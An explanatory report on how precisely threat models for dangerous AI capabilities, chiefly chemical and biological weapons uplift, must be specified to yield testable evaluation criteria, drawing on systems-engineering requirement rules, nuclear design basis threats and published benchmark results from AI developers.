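# How specific a threat model must be to yield testable criteria for dangerous AI capabilities

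## Threat models and the tests built on them

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, for the ability to cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. These tests are called dangerous capability evaluations. A simple one might ask a model laboratory troubleshooting questions and compare its score with that of trained virologists. Most of this testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and AI systems that do AI research with little human help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, describes them as a key component of the companies' own safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The results therefore matter, but they mean little to a reader who doesn't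 know which harms the testers were worried about.

A threat model is a structured account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. McCaslin and colleagues give an example of what a company might include in its report on a new model. A small group wants to make an agent from the US government's most tightly controlled list of pathogens and toxins. The group has about $15,000 to spend, and none of its members has more than an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. In this scenario, many such groups would fail at specialised laboratory technique, so an AI model that gave PhD-level advice on technique in a form beginners could follow would be worrying, and a test of laboratory troubleshooting is worth running. A biosecurity expert could dispute any of these specific assumptions, and changing one would lead to a different test.

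Threat modeling usually starts with a broad risk and narrows to specific scenarios. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, companies first pick a risk domain. They then work with outside experts to develop detailed scenarios, mostly from historical cases and guesses about what models will soon be able to do, and base their evaluations on those scenarios. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for models that use tools and act over many steps, similarly calls for threat models that draw on past bioterrorist attempts and on what new technology may enable.

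### The parts of a threat model

The most compact definition comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set out when the company would strengthen its safeguards. It defines threat models as "combinations of actors (if relevant), attack pathways, model capability bottlenecks, and types of harms". The current version, rewritten in February 2026, describes them more loosely as "the specific ways that models might pose threats" (Anthropic, 2026). The older definition is still more useful for building tests.

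The actor is the person or group that attempts the harm, with stated skills, money, time and organisation. The "if relevant" allows for cases where a model does the damage without a human attacker. The pathway is the sequence of steps from intention to harm. According to OpenAI documents quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's tests for biological weapons cover five stages of the pathway, from ideation to release.

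A bottleneck is a step at which a particular actor would probably fail without help, so it can't be identified until the actor is named. Hands-on laboratory skill may be a bottleneck for a beginner, but it would hardly trouble a state laboratory. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, pictures the harmful outcome as lying beyond a gate. Each actor arrives with a ladder that already has some rungs, such as money, expertise, materials and staff, and a model can add more. A model can explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so for most people the gate stays out of reach however good the explanation. A state with a civilian nuclear programme starts much higher up, and the same explanation might bring it appreciably closer.

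The type of harm is the outcome at the end of the pathway. The threat model needs to specify its scale as well as its type, since a biological attack could cause either a local outbreak of food poisoning or a pandemic.

Anthropic's formula leaves out two things that evaluators have to state separately. One is the baseline, meaning what the actor could achieve without the model, for example with internet search alone. Uplift is the improvement over the baseline that access to the model causes. Suppose that 20 of 100 beginners complete a task with the internet, and 35 of another 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. Evaluators could also report that the success rate rose by a factor of 1.75, or that the odds of success rose by a factor of about 2.2, and readers who see only one of these numbers will get rather different impressions. Whichever unit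 they choose, evaluators want to measure the risk the model adds beyond that of the tools an actor already has. CSIS likens this to the marginal-risk approach in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidance on misuse.

This report uses "uplift" in that sense throughout. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents conflicting uses of the word among leading organisations. Researchers at RAND use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for what bad actors could do in the real world. OpenAI seldom uses the word, but has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which is measured against an older model and needs no human participants.

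Even a carefully defined baseline can shift over time. One threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns help that a team would "otherwise" have to get from a world-leading specialist. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Without such a date, the baseline would improve with every new model, and each model might look like a small step beyond the last.

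The other missing part is the access conditions, meaning which version of the model, which tools and which safeguards the actor is assumed to encounter. Anthropic covered these under a different heading in 2025, where it told testers to assume that attackers could jailbreak a model (get it to answer requests it would normally refuse) or steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). Testers were therefore to use versions without the safety training that might hide a capability. A tester who used the ordinary chat product instead would measure refusals along with knowledge, and could get a much lower score from the same underlying model.

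### Thresholds, proxies and rule-outs

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. In 2025, Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the point where a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. This wording specifies an actor and, broadly, a harm, but it barely outlines a pathway and leaves undefined how much help is significant.

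Evaluators also can't have volunteers build a real weapon, because it would be illegal and unsafe, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Cyber evaluators set "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Evaluators always have to judge how much a proxy shows about the danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a system which answers 60% of a standard set of cyber questions will probably do about as well on further questions from that set. That result may not carry over to real attacks, because attackers' tasks don't come from the set.

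Developers usually hope for a result strong enough to rule out the capability in question. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a company that registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test would rule out expert-level skill. Novices with an undergraduate science background score 60%, and the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below them presumably can't give that help. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and a reason to test further.

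Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can support conclusions of this kind at all. Success shows that a model can do a task, but a model may also fail because the testers went about it badly. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, and it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they've done enough elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a model's best performance.

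This objection seems to me hard to answer when the claim is that a model can't do something at all. It has less force against the narrower claim that a certain kind of attacker couldn't get the model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart more or less grant this. They say that for misuse, evaluators need only consider what humans can elicit, and that evaluators can likely outperform amateurs, though perhaps not a state. A rule-out therefore needs to specify an actor, because otherwise we can't tell how hard the testers should have tried.

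### Kinds of test

The cheapest test is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring scheme. Examples are LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that might interest someone planning an attack. Writing a benchmark requires knowing which skill the questions should represent. Interpreting the score also requires people to compare the model with, so *ABC-Bench* calls for "precisely specified human baselines". A claim that a model is "better than experts" is of little use unless readers know which experts were tested, what reference material they had, and how much time they were given.

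In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get harmful help from the model. They can follow up on evasive answers, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. Before they start, they need to know what kind of attacker to play. A virologist playing a beginner has to avoid using most of what she knows, and if she plays herself, she is testing a different threat model. She also needs to know whether the model's safeguards are on.

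A human uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares how well they do. It measures uplift directly, and its organisers must decide beforehand who takes part, what proxy task they do, how long they have, what tools the comparison group can use, and what counts as success. These trials can also go wrong in ways that older kinds of trial didn't. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* mentions comparison groups that secretly use a model, and updates that change the model halfway through. The Frontier Model Forum notes that even a well-run trial is easier than a real attack in one respect, because the organisers provide a goal, a laboratory and materials that a real group would have to find for itself. Results also depend heavily on the task. CSIS reports a marked effect on written protocols in one study and no significant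 effect on laboratory work in another.

A company then has to turn scores and trial results into a conclusion about a model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three common ways to do this, which it calls relative capability, bottleneck and threat simulation assessments.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the company has already judged acceptable. If the new model is less capable in every area, or about as capable and released under similar safeguards, the earlier judgement carries over. Evaluators need a reference model and a set of benchmarks they can run on both models in the same way. They hardly need a threat model of their own, though I think the assessment still relies on the one behind the earlier judgement and inherits any flaws in it. The method also becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could matter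 a lot. A new ability, such as helping with physical laboratory work, may call for thorough testing even if the model's general scores are unremarkable.

For a bottleneck assessment, evaluators have to name the obstacle, the actor it stops, and the performance that would count as getting past it. Human expert performance is a common yardstick. If a novice with the model still works well below expert level on the key tasks, the developer may conclude that the obstacle remains. Small differences in the pathway matter because help with building a weapon and help with stealing one call for different tests. The weak point is the choice of obstacle, since a model can fail the test for the bottleneck experts chose and still contribute to the harm in a way nobody tested. Two models used together might also get an actor past an obstacle that neither could remove alone.

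In a threat simulation assessment, people using the model, or the model by itself, carry out a safe imitation of a large part of the pathway. The conclusion doesn't depend on correctly guessing the bottleneck, and analysts can combine the result with estimates of how many people might try and how often they would succeed to get a rough figure for risk. But the designers have to specify nearly everything, including the order of the steps and the constraints on the participants. These studies are also expensive, and a finding of no effect may be due to a small sample or a scenario slightly different from one that would have shown an effect.

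In principle, a developer turns to the next method when the one that takes fewer resources can't show that the risk is low enough, though in practice the methods overlap. Methods that take more resources also tend to need a more detailed threat model.

### From a label to a test

An evaluator asked to test "Does the model give CBRN uplift?" wouldn't know whom to recruit or what to have them do. The question also lumps together four kinds of weapon that pose different technical problems.

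The question "Can a person with an undergraduate science degree and three months complete this proxy task more often with the model than with the internet?" is nearly a test. It specifies whom to recruit, how long the laboratory is needed, and that the comparison group gets the internet. It doesn't specify which version of the model the participants get, or whether that version refuses dangerous requests. It also sets no margin, so 31 successes in 100 with the model against 30 in 100 with the internet would make the answer yes. Somebody also has to explain what harm, and of what size, becomes more likely when people succeed at the proxy task.

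Developers' own documents differ on how many of these gaps a threat model must close before a test result can show anything conclusive. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm. In the passages that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, OpenAI sets aside some other capabilities as needing more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure them. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it built its recommendations around strong arguments for safety instead.

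## What makes a requirement testable in engineering and nuclear security

Engineers had to decide how much detail a test needs long before anyone tested AI models. A customer who orders a satellite or a train writes down what it must do. If the wording is ambiguous, then when the machine is judged years later, the customer and supplier will each favor the reading that suits them. Engineers have developed wording rules to prevent such disputes as part of systems engineering, the discipline of designing and managing complex products.

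The international standard for requirements is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, *Systems and software engineering* (2018), which its publishers confirmed as current in 2025. NASA's systems engineering handbook includes a checklist, *How to Write a Good Requirement*. The most detailed advice on wording is in the *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), a professional body.

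### Qualities and words

Under the international standard, a requirement is a statement that expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions. INCOSE calls a requirement verifiable if its wording lets someone check, "to the approving authority's satisfaction", that the finished system meets it, so a particular authority has to accept the evidence. A requirement is unverifiable if objective readers, such as a designer and a tester, could interpret it differently.

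INCOSE's summary sheet *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) lists nine qualities of a good requirement. It should be necessary, at the right level of detail, unambiguous, complete, singular, feasible, verifiable, correct, and written to an agreed pattern. Several of these qualities affect whether a requirement can be tested. A singular requirement covers one thing, so a system can't meet only part of it. A complete one states the conditions under which it applies. A feasible one can be met within limits of cost, technology and law, and INCOSE treats an infeasible requirement as unverifiable too.

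Much of the guidance lists words to avoid. INCOSE warns against "significant", "adequate", "sufficient" and "reasonable", and advises caution with most words ending in "-ly". NASA adds "safe", "robust" and "user-friendly". These words appear to set a standard but leave the reader to decide what it is. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells*, a 2016 paper, turned the language criteria of the international standard into a catalogue of "smells", or wording that suggests a problem. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024) uses such a catalogue to measure how testable a requirement is, partly by checking it against a dictionary of suspect words. Its list includes comparatives, because a phrase like "more exact" relates the system to another system or an earlier situation. Uplift is also a comparison, so it needs a stated baseline.

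A less obvious problem is the phrase "shall be able to", which INCOSE objects to because a system that works once in 100 tries is strictly able to do the job. INCOSE also objects to "a user". In a requirement for baby food, the user is arguably the baby, so a tester who read the requirement literally might check whether a baby can order, open and serve the food. The writer presumably meant the adult feeding the baby, and should have defined "the User" that way in a glossary.

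Engineers don't always follow these rules, sometimes with good reason. *Linguistic Analysis of Requirements of a Space Project* (2014) checked two of INCOSE's rules, on conjunctions and pronouns, against requirements that engineers at the French space agency had used. The rules made sense in some cases but couldn't be applied literally in others. For instance, avoiding every pronoun produces clumsy repetition in a document that is supposed to be concise.

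### One requirement, rewritten

A hypothetical hospital requirement reads, "The emergency generator shall be able to supply adequate power quickly when needed." An inspector could pass or fail almost any generator under this wording.

The writer can start by deleting "be able to", so that the generator has to supply the power. "Adequate" then needs a number, and the number has to come from somewhere. Suppose the operating theatres, intensive care unit and emergency lighting together draw 350 kilowatts. With some margin, the requirement becomes a load of 400 kilowatts. How quickly the generator must start depends on how long the medical equipment can run on its own batteries. If the weakest battery lasts 15 seconds, a limit of 10 seconds is reasonable, while a limit of one minute would be just as precise and no use at all. "When needed" becomes a condition that a meter can detect:

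"When mains voltage has stayed below 90% of normal for one second, the generator shall supply a 400-kilowatt load within 10 seconds."

A tester can now cut the mains, connect a dummy load and time the result. A diesel engine that starts promptly in June may not in January, so the writer also specifies a range of outdoor temperatures, say from −15°C to 40°C. A separate requirement covers how long the generator must keep running, because it could start perfectly and then run out of fuel. One successful start is weak evidence, so the test plan also has to set the number of starts and allowed failures on statistical grounds.

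NASA suggests checking numbers like these by asking what would happen if the tolerance were doubled or tripled. If the generator took 20 seconds to start, the weakest battery would already be flat, so the 10-second limit is worth paying for. If the meter took two seconds to detect the power cut, nothing would go wrong, so the hospital could relax that figure if a slower meter were cheaper.

### From need to test and back

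Engineers then choose how to check the requirement. NASA's *Product Verification* describes four methods. Inspection means looking at the product, which is enough to check whether a safety pin has a red flag marked "Remove Before Flight". Demonstration means showing that something works without collecting detailed data, as when a pilot sits in a cockpit mock-up to show that they can reach every control. Testing means operating the product under controlled conditions and recording detailed measurements, and it takes the most resources. Analysis means predicting performance by calculation or simulation, generally when engineers have no finished product or prototype. The hospital's engineers could test the generator's start in mild weather and use analysis to predict whether it would start at −15°C.

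AI evaluations fit this scheme fairly well. A red-teamer who gets a dangerous answer out of a model has given a demonstration, which proves that the model can produce the answer but gives little evidence of how often it will. A human uplift trial is a test, so it should follow NASA's advice that participants represent the eventual users in skills, knowledge and training. When a result is unexpected, engineers should stop and work out whether the product or the procedure was at fault. AI evaluators face the same question when a model fails a task.

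Each requirement also needs traceability, a documented link to the need behind it and to the test that checks it. ISO/IEC/IEEE describes this as a path up to a "parent" requirement and down to its "children". The links are often recorded in a table, such as NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix*, which lists an identifier, a source document and a verification method for every "shall" statement. In the hospital example, the 10-second limit traces back to the 15-second battery. If the hospital buys ventilators whose batteries last only five seconds, engineers can see which requirement and which test have to change. The table also exposes requirements that nobody tests and tests that serve no requirement, which may include an AI benchmark that a company runs mainly because it is easy to run.

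Passing every test doesn't prove that the customer got the right product. NASA defines verification as checking that the product was made right, and validation as checking that it was the right product. Engineers usually verify in a controlled setting, against the written requirements. They validate in realistic conditions, with typical users where possible, against what the customer wanted. The generator might pass every start-up test, and then a real power cut could reveal that a new wing with 20 intensive care beds is on a circuit it doesn't feed. NASA's *Product Validation* acknowledges that systems sometimes pass verification but fail validation. Its main remedy is to develop a solid concept of operations early, meaning an account of how people will use the system and in what circumstances.

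A threat model serves much the same purpose for a dangerous capability evaluation. In the earlier example of a rule-out based on a score below 60% on a troubleshooting test, anyone with the answer sheet can verify that a model scored 55%. Validating the rule-out requires showing that such a model would be harmless in the hands of the people the company is worried about, and neither the answer sheet nor a more precise score can show that.

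### An AI threshold under the same rules

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for models that could "significantly help" people acquire and use CBRN weapons is a fair example to check against these rules, because other developers' thresholds use similar language. An engineer applying the rules would find fault with nearly every part of the threshold.

| Part of the threshold | Problem | What a tester would need |
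|---|---|---|
| Could | One success in 100 attempts might satisfy it | A success rate or a limit on attempts |
| Significantly | A vague adverb | The size of the improvement that counts |
| Help | A comparison with nothing to compare against | What the same people achieve without the model |
| People | Anyone, alone or in a group of any size | A defined actor |
| A basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree | An example in place of a boundary | A rule for whom to recruit |
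| Make or obtain, and deploy | Several different acts in one statement | A separate criterion for each act |
| CBRN weapons | A group label in place of a list | Named kinds of weapon and a scale of harm |

INCOSE accepts some vague adjectives in high-level business statements, as long as they are unambiguous at that level and someone breaks them down into verifiable requirements lower down. By that standard, "significantly help" is acceptable in a company policy as the top line of a longer specification. It becomes a problem if nobody writes the lower-level requirements, or if the company writes them only after seeing the results.

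Vague wording also gives an AI developer more freedom than it would give an ordinary supplier. INCOSE criticises a requirement that an airport system display "relevant" aircraft, partly because it lets the supplier decide which aircraft are relevant, when that decision belongs to the customer. Its improved version specifies aircraft within 20 kilometres of the airfield. A company that tests its own model against its own threshold has no customer to make that decision, so if "significantly" is left undefined, the company that wants to release the model decides what it means.

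### The design basis threat

Nuclear security offers a closer precedent, because its requirements are about an attacker. A design basis threat is a written description of the adversary that a nuclear site must be able to defend against. It covers the attackers' numbers, weapons, equipment and training, and any help they have from insiders. Because the description is specific, a regulator can order a plant's guards to stop an attack by such a group, then test them with mock attackers who match it. An order to stop terrorism in general wouldn't be sensible, since some attacks would defeat any private guard force.

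In the United States, the rule is section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian nuclear plants, revised it in 2007. The published text describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know enough to find the equipment they want to destroy. They may attack in one or more groups, through one or more entry points. An insider may give them information, or may disable alarms and join the attack. They have automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicles for land and water. The rule also covers attacks by insiders, vehicle and boat bombs, and cyber attacks.

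The public rule doesn't say how many attackers there are, exactly which weapons they carry, or how large the bombs are. The commission keeps those details in restricted guidance for people who need them. Alone, the public rule would fail INCOSE's tests because it refers to "suitable weapons" and "sufficient knowledge". Guards can train against it because the restricted documents supply the missing details, and the public can still see what sort of attacker the government has in mind.

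The mock attacks are called force-on-force exercises, and in 2005 Congress required them at least once every three years at each nuclear power plant. Inspectors first study the plant's defences for weak points. A mock adversary team, with capabilities based on the design basis threat, then tries to reach and simulate destroying a set of equipment whose loss could lead to a release of radiation. Both sides use weapons fitted with lasers that register hits. For safety reasons, the plant knows roughly when the exercise will happen, so the guards are less surprised than they would be in a real attack.

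The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had strengthened the threat after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its report, *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), found the process generally logical. Trained staff had based their recommended changes on what terrorists had shown they could do. But the staff changed some of these recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to some of the proposed weapons. Commission officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO criticized the process for making the threat appear to depend on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against. It recommended separating the staff who assess threats from the gathering of industry feedback, and giving the commissioners explicit criteria for their decisions.

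GAO raised a similar problem in 2004 with the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons sites. The department's new design basis threat was, in most cases, weaker than the intelligence community's estimate on which it was supposed to be based. That year GAO also questioned the independence of the team that played the adversary in mock attacks, because the company that supplied it also guarded about half of the plants. At an exercise GAO observed for its 2006 report, a lapse in keeping the planned scenario secret may have helped the guards perform better. Leaked test questions can inflate an AI model's score in much the same way.

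The industry was right to raise feasibility, which INCOSE also counts as a quality of a good requirement. But who might attack a plant is a factual question, while whom a private guard force should have to stop is a policy question. If an agency answers both with a single number, outsiders can't tell whether the number fell because the threat looked smaller or the defence too expensive. AI developers could face the same problem, since a company that finds a high risk in its own threat model would also need more safeguards.

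### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers usually test for behaviour they want, while evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities mostly test for behaviour they hope not to find, which makes requirements harder to word. NASA wants requirements stated positively, and INCOSE warns against absolutes such as "never" and "100% reliability". The requirement "The model shall never help anyone build a weapon" breaks both rules, and no finite number of tests could verify it. The acceptable failure rate also depends on the threat model. A generator that starts only once in 100 attempts is useless, but a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 100 attempts may be all an attacker needs, if attempts take little effort and the attacker can recognise the right answer. The same rate is much less worrying if each attempt takes months of laboratory work.

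An attacker, unlike a power cut, also studies the generator and looks for a way round it. The design basis threat accounts for this by limiting the attackers' means while leaving them some freedom in how to use them. An AI evaluator can do the same by fixing the participants' skills, budget and time and letting them decide what to ask the model. This works for red-teaming and uplift trials, but not for a fixed list of questions, which tests only the approaches its writers thought of. Even a flexible mock attacker stays within the written description. The commission left deliberate aircraft crashes out of the 2007 rule and dealt with them separately, although some members of the public had asked it to include them. A force-on-force exercise couldn't reveal anything about that danger, but critics could object to the omission because it was public.

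AI evaluation probably differs most from these fields in validation. In a force-on-force exercise, the attackers only pretend to destroy equipment, and engineers use well-understood physics to work out what its loss would do to the reactor. The inference from a harmless laboratory task to a biological attack is far less certain, and nobody can check it by carrying out the attack. An AI evaluator can write a criterion as verifiable as the generator's 10-second requirement, but the claim that it corresponds to real danger will rest partly on expert judgement. Traceability therefore matters more than it does for a generator, because readers can't challenge the link between the proxy task and the harm if they can't see what that link is supposed to be.

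A requirement can include a number even when the right value is uncertain. NASA prefers a best estimate marked "To Be Resolved" to a blank marked "To Be Determined". The estimate should come with a rationale, a description of what would settle it, the name of the person responsible, and a deadline. A developer unsure how much help is "significant" could propose an uplift of 15 percentage points on a named proxy task, explain why, and promise to revisit the figure before testing its next model. Experts might well think the figure is too high or too low, but they could say so before the results came in.

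## The argument that broad risk labels make results uninterpretable

Suppose a company reports that its new model scored 70% on tests for "CBRN uplift". A reader can't tell from this whether the model is dangerous, and critics of such tests argue that the company can't tell either. Their argument has three premises:

1. A label such as "CBRN uplift" covers many actors, routes and harms.
2. A test samples only some of them.
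3. Unless the company states which ones, neither a high score nor a low score supports a conclusion about the label.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is slightly too strong because it has an exception, which developers rely on whenever they declare a model safe.

### What the label covers and what a test samples

Developers usually test for chemical and biological risks together. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI, points out that a pathogen can multiply and spread after its release, while the harm from a chemical is limited by the quantity released. The danger from a chemical also depends on the reaction that produces it, the scale of production and the route of exposure. Even 500 questions about toxic substances might therefore reveal little about whether a model could help anyone make one.

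Even a label limited to biology is broad enough to make results hard to interpret. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," the researcher David Manheim said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a government programme might want help with advanced techniques or industrial production, while a small extremist cell would more likely ask basic questions. Narrowing the label to fewer weapons helps only a little. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the category "Biological and Chemical" where the company's 2024 policy had CBRN, which drops radiological and nuclear weapons but still covers the same range of attackers.

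The sampling described in the second premise can work for opinion polls because pollsters can draw names at random from a list of voters. Nobody has a list of all the ways to cause harm with a model, so evaluators choose questions that they can write and score. Ackerman and colleagues say that most evaluators have collected as many questions as possible across a broad range of topics, and that the average can then mislead. For example, suppose a test has 25 questions on each of four tasks. One model correctly answers every question on one task and none on the others, while a second correctly answers about a quarter of the questions on each task. Both score about 25%, but only the first could guide someone through a whole task.

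The sample can also omit whole stages of an attack. According to Transformer, most biological evaluations concern laboratory work, and researchers know less about the operational side. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult made enough sarin to kill hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people on the Tokyo subway, but released it so ineffectively that 14 died. A test of chemistry knowledge alone would not have covered the step where the cult most needed help.

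Even tests with similar descriptions can produce different results. The BioLP-bench paper compares its test of whether models can find mistakes in laboratory protocols with a similar test called ProtocolQA. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA but 17% on BioLP-bench, and an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7%. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* report describes a biology model that equals or beats the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on every biological and chemical test listed except one, on virology troubleshooting, an exception that a single "biology score" would hide.

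### When a score can support a conclusion

The third premise does not distinguish high scores from low ones, although they bear on different claims. In principle, it is easier to prove that a model gives CBRN uplift than to prove that it gives none. A single solid case of the model helping one actor along one route would prove uplift, but proving its absence requires ruling it out for every actor and every route.

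Low benchmark scores tend to support conclusions about a broad risk label more readily than high ones. A high score doesn't demonstrate uplift, because the model has only answered questions and nobody has tried to use the answers. A low score can support a broad claim of safety if every route to harm requires the tested skill. For example, a model that can't follow a simple recipe presumably can't coach a beginner through laboratory work for any weapon. The argument's premise should therefore be that a score supports a conclusion about the label only if someone can explain how the tested task relates to the routes the label covers, which requires knowing what the test sampled.

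Luca Righetti, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied this kind of reasoning to OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024. OpenAI had raised the model's CBRN risk rating to "medium" because it helped trained experts plan an attack significantly more than Google did. The rating would have been "high" if the model enabled anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a known CBRN threat. OpenAI's policy would then have barred release until safeguards lowered the risk.

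OpenAI said the model was below that level because creating such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that models can't replace. The company was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before finishing the test. In the meantime, it cited three multiple-choice tests as evidence.

Righetti asked whether each test is clearly easier than the real task, in this case helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether the model clearly fails it. If both are true, the model can't do the real task. If the test is harder than the real task, failing it proves little, and if the model does well, the danger remains possible.

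| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than the real task? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 57% | 74.5% near-final, 81% final | About 79%, with internet search | Probably | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% near-final | Not reported | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Cloning Scenarios | 39.4% | 39.4% near-final | About 60%, with specialised software | No | It scored well below experts |

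ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. FutureHouse took ordinary laboratory protocols and introduced errors or left out details, and the model has to choose the right correction. Righetti thought this was easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been good evidence of safety. But the final version of o1-preview did about as well as experts who could use Google. OpenAI's report didn't include the expert score, which Righetti found in the benchmark's original paper.

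The tacit-knowledge test covered details that specialists know but published papers often omit. OpenAI gave no example questions and no expert score, so outsiders couldn't answer either of Righetti's questions with confidence. Experts might not beat the model's 69% if the test contains mistakes. Righetti noted that on GPQA, a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% of the questions had uncontroversially correct answers. The average could also hide a score of 90% on one pathogen and 40% on another, which matters because an attacker needs only one pathogen.

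On Cloning Scenarios, which involves planning multi-step experiments with DNA, o1-preview did clearly worse than experts. Random guessing would have scored 20%. But FutureHouse wrote the test to see whether models could help professional biologists, who typically needed 10 to 60 minutes per question. A model could fail it and still be useful to a novice, because some attacks might need easier cloning work and some CBRN threats involve no cloning at all.

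The score may also have been too low. OpenAI's model had to answer in one go and without DNA software, while a novice could work through a problem with the model step by step. On an earlier set of long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with help from GPT-4o, though OpenAI later reported a score near zero for GPT-4o alone. Righetti cautioned that the questions or the scoring might have changed in between. There is even less evidence that DNA software would have raised the score. When the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools a month later, it found no clear effect on the cloning test.

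Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could. His conclusion doesn't show that the model was dangerous. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough to make his analysis possible, which most other companies hadn't done.

The label caused only part of the problem, since the missing expert score would have been a problem under any label. OpenAI had specified an actor (the person with basic training) and a bottleneck (hands-on skill), but not which "known CBRN threat" this person was trying to create. All three tests were about biology, so they provided little evidence about chemical weapons. Without a particular threat to compare against, nobody could determine whether Cloning Scenarios was easier than the real task.

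### From low scores to high ones

Few of these tests could now produce the clear failure that Righetti looked for. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have come close to the maximum score or passed human performance on several parts of LAB-Bench. They have also passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios, though the paper repeats earlier caveats about how that score was measured.

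The successor, LABBench2, is harder. Models get longer protocols and no list of possible answers, and the new cloning tasks require them to design an entire procedure, which software checks. Accuracy is 26% to 46% lower, depending on the model and type of task. Harder tests can again distinguish between strong models, but they don't restore the old argument for safety, because a harder test is less likely to be clearly easier than the real task, so failing it rules out less.

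OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* report (April 2026) keeps some older tests, including an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and the tacit-knowledge test, and also lists a newer one called TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI lists ProtocolQA under "wet lab capabilities", although models answer in text and use no lab equipment. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that builds biological evaluations, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert human score on its fixed question sets. Results on multi-step tasks were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the next flagship model was highly capable on all of the organisation's biology benchmarks.

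Ho and Berg (2025) had already asked what such scores mean in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review from the research organisation Epoch AI. They examined what eight developers had published about their biological tests. They found no results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek, and Meta had mentioned testing Llama 4 but gave almost no detail. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

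The most common benchmarks were parts of LAB-Bench, parts of WMDP, and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot difficult virology experiments. LAB-Bench and WMDP had largely saturated, meaning that the best models were near the highest score they could realistically get, but the virology test had not. OpenAI's o3 had the top score on it, 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model beat the experts, but Ho and Berg thought this label was probably a mistake.

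Ho and Berg considered the virology test the most informative of the three because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. They had doubts about the other two because an attacker could look up the correct version of a protocol altered for ProtocolQA, and many WMDP questions resembled science quiz questions.

They also concluded that a low score on these benchmarks is more informative than a high one, as in McCaslin and colleagues' example of a 60% cut-off. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes an attack difficult, such as manual skill and access to a laboratory, so a model can pass and still be little help to an attacker. But low scores can mislead too, because a model with a low average score can still give complete help with one task, as in Ackerman and colleagues' example. A low score is therefore reassuring mainly when the model does badly on every task and the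 attacker can't avoid the step being tested.

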